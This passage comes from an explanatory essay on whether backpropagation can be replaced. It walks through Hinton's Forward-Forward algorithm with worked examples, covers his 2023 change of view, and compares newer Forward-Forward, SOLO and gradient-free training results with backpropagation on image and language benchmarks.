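where θ is a threshold. If three units have activities of 1, 2 and 0, the goodness is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. With a threshold of 3, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. If a false image gives activities of 1, 1 and 0, its goodness is 2 and the probability is 0.27.

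Each layer has its own loss. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) uses a form taken from Hinton, log(1 + e^−(G − θ)) for real data and log(1 + e^(G − θ)) for false data. In the example the two losses are 0.13 and 0.31, so the layer has more to learn from the false image. For a weight leading into an active unit, the size of the gradient is the error in the probability times twice the unit's activity times the weight's input. On the real image the error is 0.12, and the unit with activity 2 gets an upward push of 0.12 × 2 × 2 = 0.48 per unit of input. On the false image the error is 0.27, and a unit with activity 1 gets a downward push of 0.54 per unit of input.

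That calculation uses only information available inside the layer. It needs no weights from the layer above, so the weight transport problem does not arise. The method still uses gradients, though, and *FFCL* (2024) describes the update as backpropagation through a single layer.

A layer has to scale its activities to a standard length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could reach the same classification from the strength of its input alone, without learning anything new. In the example, (1, 2, 0) becomes (0.45, 0.89, 0), which keeps the pattern but removes the information about goodness. In *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) describe the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one network with many.

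To classify a new image, the trained network can try every label in turn. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the network processes the image once with each label and adds up the layers' goodness values each time. It then picks the label with the highest total, so classifying an image among ten digits takes ten forward passes. A quicker way is to train one extra layer that predicts the label from the network's activity in a single pass.

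According to Chen, the original Forward-Forward algorithm reached roughly 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 35 points below convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hinton's networks were not convolutional. But Bartunov and colleagues had found only a modest gap on CIFAR-10 between backpropagation with and without shared weights, so the training method probably accounts for much of the difference. A likely reason is that Forward-Forward, unlike backpropagation, trains early layers without information about how their outputs affect later layers.

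Hinton had other reasons to propose Forward-Forward, and *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) lists two advantages he claimed for it. One was that it is a more plausible model of learning in the cortex, because it neither sends errors backward nor stores activity for a later backward pass. As in the Boltzmann machine, both its phases carry the same kind of signal.

The other was that it could run on very low-power analog hardware, which would make much larger networks practical. An analog chip represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and can do a forward pass with little power. Jaiswal and colleagues explain that backpropagation cancels this saving because it has to store the activities for the backward pass. Storing them requires converting them to digital form, and the converters take up most of the chip's area and power. The backward pass also interrupts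 the flow of new data, which is similar to Hinton's objection about the eyes.

### The change of mind in 2023

Hinton discussed backpropagation in October 2023 on a panel at the tenth-anniversary meeting of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). That spring, he said, he had been thinking about analog computing and how to save energy when he "suddenly realized" that digital systems trained with backpropagation might be better than what people have. He said he now believed these systems were "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that needed humans to create it because it uses too much energy to have evolved.

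His first reason was that digital systems can pack much more knowledge into far fewer weights, as he had argued to Stephen Hanson the year before. His second was that they can exist in many copies that behave identically. Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher on the same panel, pointed out one benefit of this: a machine, unlike a person, can pass on what it has learned by handing over its weights. Hinton had told Ford in 2018 that people cannot give each other their connection strengths, which would be useless anyway because no two brains are the same. He presented this then as a fact about how knowledge spreads, but by 2023 he counted it as a weakness of brains.

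Hinton also withdrew an argument for imitating the brain. He told the panel that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but said, "I no longer really believe that." The usual evidence had been that people learn from far fewer examples. Hinton now thought this comparison was unfair, because it set an MIT undergraduate with years of learning against a network that started from nothing. He said the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and a large language model are both given a new task. He cited no measurements, but his point removes much of the reason for claim B, that the brain's method would be worth trying in machines.

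Hinton held on to part of the idea. He still expected AI to adopt fast weights, temporary connection strengths that differ for every input, once suitable hardware existed. According to CBMM's transcript, others on the panel held similar views. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had concluded four or five years earlier that leading systems were moving away from the brain, and thought neuroscience's influence on AI had perhaps peaked. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and then chief scientist of OpenAI, thought there might be one to three more big ideas left to borrow.

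## What do transformers and the rival training methods show?

In June 2017, three months before Hinton spoke to Axios, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer. They trained it by backpropagation, and so did the developers of the large language models that followed. These models' achievements bear directly on claim C, that AI cannot advance much without a replacement for backpropagation. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls backpropagation "both the engine and the bottleneck" of training such models. The bottleneck is one reason researchers still look for a replacement.

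### Text supplies its own answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and attention lets each vector take in information from the tokens before it. An output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Backpropagation passes the error back through all the layers, as in the two-weight example.

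Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Much of Hinton's complaint about labelled data does not apply to this kind of training, because the text supplies the targets, as it did for Bengio's network in the early 1990s. Hinton told Ford in 2018 that children might learn in a similar way, by predicting what will happen next and then seeing whether they were right. When Ford asked whether unsupervised learning was one of the main obstacles for AI, Hinton agreed, but added that supervised learning algorithms can do one form of it, predicting what comes next.

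Networks now train on far more data than they did in 2012, when Hinton's students used about a million labelled photographs. Yin and colleagues trained each of their language models on 15 billion tokens, and those models are small by current standards.

### How far backpropagation has come

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large amount of data. If he is right, most of what these systems can do depends on the next-token training described above.

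overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had an average loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. That may look like a small gain for such a large change in ability, but the remaining errors are in the places where the next token is hard to work out.

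Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the same figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Progress in the earlier period was uneven, since the loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, more than the fitted line falls in three years. Even so, the recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method has stopped improving. Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion in the title of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

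In 2017 James Somers suggested that progress might level off if researchers had already got nearly everything out of backpropagation. Hinton himself expected progress to be slower than it was. He told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before big neural networks were really as good as people at reasoning. Eight years later, such networks were producing new mathematics.

All this counts strongly against claim C. Someone could still defend LeVine's wording, that progress would need "entirely new methods", because the transformer was new and developers have added much to it since. But those methods changed the network, the data and what the training rewards, and still used backpropagation to compute the gradient. The failures that critics listed in 2017 were therefore poor evidence that the gradient was the problem.

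The same record doesn't show that backpropagation is the best possible method. Developers have spent years choosing network designs, chips and software that work well with it, and no rival has had comparable investment. The transformer became popular because it learned well by backpropagation, and a different design might work better with another training method. The evidence on the rivals comes from much smaller experiments, in which researchers train similar networks with backpropagation and with a rival method.

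### Forward-Forward on harder images

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately, reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022. Other researchers have since adapted it to convolutional networks, whose layers have many channels, each recording how strongly one feature appears at every position in the image. Early adaptations gave each category its own group of channels, which becomes impractical for ImageNet's thousand categories.

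Gong, Staszewski and Xu removed this restriction in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025). They divided every channel into patches and calculated the goodness of each patch, so a layer produced a long list of values instead of a single score. Fixed random weights turned the list into a score for each category, and the layer learned from the error in those scores. The method keeps Hinton's goodness and separately trained layers, but it needs no false data and only one forward pass instead of the two that gave the algorithm its name.

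Gong and colleagues reached 51.58% accuracy on ImageNet, the first successful use of a Forward-Forward method on that dataset. In the 2018 tests that Hinton took part in, feedback alignment reached only about 7% and target propagation less than 2%. But Gong and colleagues used a network with four times the usual number of channels and gave no backpropagation result for it. On an eight-layer network trained both ways, their method reached 23.04% and backpropagation 46.16%. Forward-Forward is also not the most accurate alternative in their comparison. Recursive local representation alignment, which gives each layer a target derived from the layer above, reached 69.22% on ImageNet. However, it has to finish a full forward pass before it can update any layer, which gives up part of the advantage of learning locally.

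Chen asked whether Forward-Forward still trailed backpropagation because of weak versions of the algorithm or because it trains layers separately. Chen compared a strong version, in which every layer also learns how sharply to scale its goodness, with backpropagation on the same basic network and training schedule. Forward-Forward trailed by 2.40 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 categories instead of ten.

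Chen found the opposite on artificial data labeled by another network. Forward-Forward's advantage over backpropagation grew with the number of categories, reaching 2 points at 50 categories. Adding categories of real images also requires finer distinctions, such as between similar animals, while the artificial tasks lack this difficulty. That could explain the different results, and a test on CIFAR-100 supports this explanation. Sorting the images into 20 broad groups instead of 100 narrow ones shrank the gap between the methods from 11.35 points to 7.99, although training stopped long before either method had finished improving.

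The same version reached only 49.4% on ImageNet-100, which contains full-size images from 100 of ImageNet's categories. Chen had no matched backpropagation network for that test and called the result a ceiling for realistic images. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) have already exceeded it in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, reaching 73.01%, or 71.60% without an extra layer that corrects mismatches between separately trained parts of the network.

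Their improvement came from measuring which features occur together. Suppose two channels each respond at one of two positions in a patch. In one image both respond at the first position, with activities (1, 0) and (1, 0). In another they respond at different positions, with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each channel's sum of squares is 1 in both images, so ordinary goodness is the same for both. Adding the channels together before squaring gives 2² + 0² = 4 for the first image and 1² + 1² = 2 for the second. Jiang and colleagues let each layer learn which combinations of channels to add, and measured goodness at two patch sizes.

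On CIFAR-100 their method slightly beat backpropagation, but the comparison depends on the baseline. Three groups trained versions of the same eight-layer design, with these results:

| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Forward-Forward method | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 65.34% | 69.11% |
| Chen | 67.28% | 73.21% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 70.80% | 70.22% |

Against Chen's baseline, the newest method would be about 2.4 points behind. Chen's figures somewhat overstate both methods' accuracy, because they are the best test-image scores from any check during training, and the backpropagation network had an extra output at every layer. It is fair to call the results on CIFAR-100 roughly equal, but that did not hold on ImageNet-100, where Jiang and colleagues got 87.61% from backpropagation, 14.6 points more than from their own method.

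As a compromise, they also let the gradient pass within small blocks of layers but not between blocks. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 73.01% with single layers to 78.22% with blocks of two and 83.98% with blocks of four. The networks differed in other small ways, but the pattern suggests that early layers benefit from information about how later layers will use their output, and that even a short backward pass supplies much of that information.

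Forward-Forward could still be worth using if it saved enough memory by not storing activity for a backward pass. Jiang and colleagues measured 39% less peak memory than for backpropagation, partly because their network had about a quarter as many weights. Chen compared Forward-Forward with backpropagation that saved memory in a standard way, by processing each batch of images in smaller groups and adding up the gradients before changing the weights. On a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes, backpropagation then needed 4.18 gigabytes and handled 157 images a second, while Forward-Forward needed 7.90 gigabytes and handled 138. Chen left open whether separate layers would help more when training is spread over several chips.

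### Language models with a shorter backward pass

SOLO, which Yin and colleagues published in September 2026, explores that possibility for language models. Engineers often spread a large model's layers over several chips in a pipeline. With backpropagation, the chip holding the first layers must store their activity and wait for the error to return from all the others. Local learning removes the wait by dividing the network into blocks and passing no gradient between them. Each block needs its own learning signal, so during training it gets a small temporary network, called a head, that predicts the next token from the block's output.

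Earlier methods gave every head its own output layer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, that adds about 67 million weights per head. Each block also learned nothing about the blocks after it. In SOLO, all the heads use a read-only copy of the final output layer, normally one training step old. Training updates the original layer only through the final prediction.

The gradients show what this restores. With backpropagation, the error signal reaching the end of a block is

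g = Mᵀ Wᵀ δ,

where δ is the error in the final probabilities, W is the output layer, and M describes how the block's output affects the last layer's activity through everything in between. The raised T means that the signal travels through those weights in reverse. With SOLO, the signal is

g = τ Jᵀ W̄ᵀ δₖ,

where δₖ is the error of the block's own head, J describes the effect of the block's output through that head, W̄ is the copied output layer and τ is a scale that the head learns. M and δ depend on later blocks processing the current text, so a block that needed them would have to wait. W is a stored set of weights that changes a little at each step, and a slightly old copy does almost as well. In tests on a small model, SOLO's gradients had a similarity of 0.70 to those of backpropagation, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With separate output layers the figure was 0.52.

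Yin and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes with each method. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on six tests of language and common sense, without any further training for the tests:

| Weights | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 (41.5%) | 29.05 (41.5%) | 31.19 (41.0%) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 (45.9%) | 22.29 (45.4%) | 23.59 (45.0%) |
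| 2 billion | 20.93 (46.1%) | 21.57 (45.8%) | 22.21 (45.3%) |

SOLO stayed within one point of backpropagation in average accuracy at every size. This is much better than any earlier local method had done in language, and it is the first such result with models of more than a billion weights. With two blocks, the perplexity gap fell from 1.01 to 0.68 and then 0.64 as the models grew.

The gap narrowed less in proportion, from 3.6% of backpropagation's perplexity for the smallest model to about 3.1% for both larger ones. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it almost disappeared at 2 billion weights, but only because backpropagation did worse there than at 1.3 billion (a perplexity of 22.7 instead of 20.0). SOLO did not improve between those sizes either. The largest model's 15 billion training tokens, only 7.5 per weight, were probably too few for it to benefit from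 its extra weights. The results therefore don't show whether the gap would close in a model trained at full scale. SOLO with two blocks also used 11–13% more computation per token than backpropagation, because of the heads.

The gain in speed came from a different model, with 96 layers and 1.2 billion weights spread over eight chips. SOLO cut the peak memory for stored activity from 17.4 gigabytes to 2.5. Using the freed memory for larger batches, it processed up to 1.44 times as much text per second as the best backpropagation run with the standard pipeline schedule. On 24-layer models like the ones in the table, with batches of the same size, SOLO ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of backpropagation in a pipeline, because the heads made up more of the work. Yin and colleagues have not yet shown the accuracy and the higher speed in the same model. SOLO's more distinctive advantage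 was its tolerance of slow connections. When they slowed the connection between two chips to one gigabit per second, backpropagation lost 51% of its speed and SOLO lost 1.2%, so SOLO could make it easier to train one model on computers in different places.

SOLO still depends on backpropagation. The gradient passes back through 12 layers in each block when there are two blocks, and through six when there are four. It also passes through the head and the copied output layer. Every backward step uses the forward weights, so SOLO does not solve the weight transport problem. It is also not easy to keep splitting the network into smaller blocks. Eight blocks of three layers would have added 89% more computation per token in the smallest model, and Yin and colleagues did not try this.

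### Training a transformer without gradients

In *Beyond Backpropagation* (July 2026), Zhao trained a model without gradients by changing one randomly chosen weight at a time and keeping the change if the loss did not rise. This is close to the method Hinton called "dumb" when he explained to Ford why backpropagation is so much faster.

The method works surprisingly well on small problems. A five-layer network reached 98.30% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.19% for backpropagation when both used the whole training set at every step. Zhao's program saved time by storing the activity of earlier layers while it tried many changes in a later one, but training still took about two and a half hours to level off, compared with 23 minutes for backpropagation. The method can also train networks whose weights take only a few fixed values, or whose units have no usable slope, where backpropagation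 needs approximations.

Zhao's language model was a three-layer transformer that predicted one character at a time from a set of 65. After 48 hours of training on one graphics chip, it predicted the next character of unseen Shakespeare correctly 47% of the time. It had learned to lay out speeches under speakers' names, but it wrote lines such as "my prother sabely, make it." Its dimensions imply roughly 150,000 weights, so SOLO's largest model was more than 10,000 times bigger.

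Larger networks need many more trials. The five-layer digit network needed 5 million trials for its 335,000 weights, or about 15 per weight. At the same rate, a model with 2 billion weights would need 30 billion trials, each with a new measurement of the loss. Trying several changes at once might reduce the number of trials, but in Zhao's tests on digits it lowered accuracy in networks of the same width because fewer of the changes helped. Zhao calls slow transformer training the method's core limitation and presents the method as a complement to backpropagation rather than a replacement.
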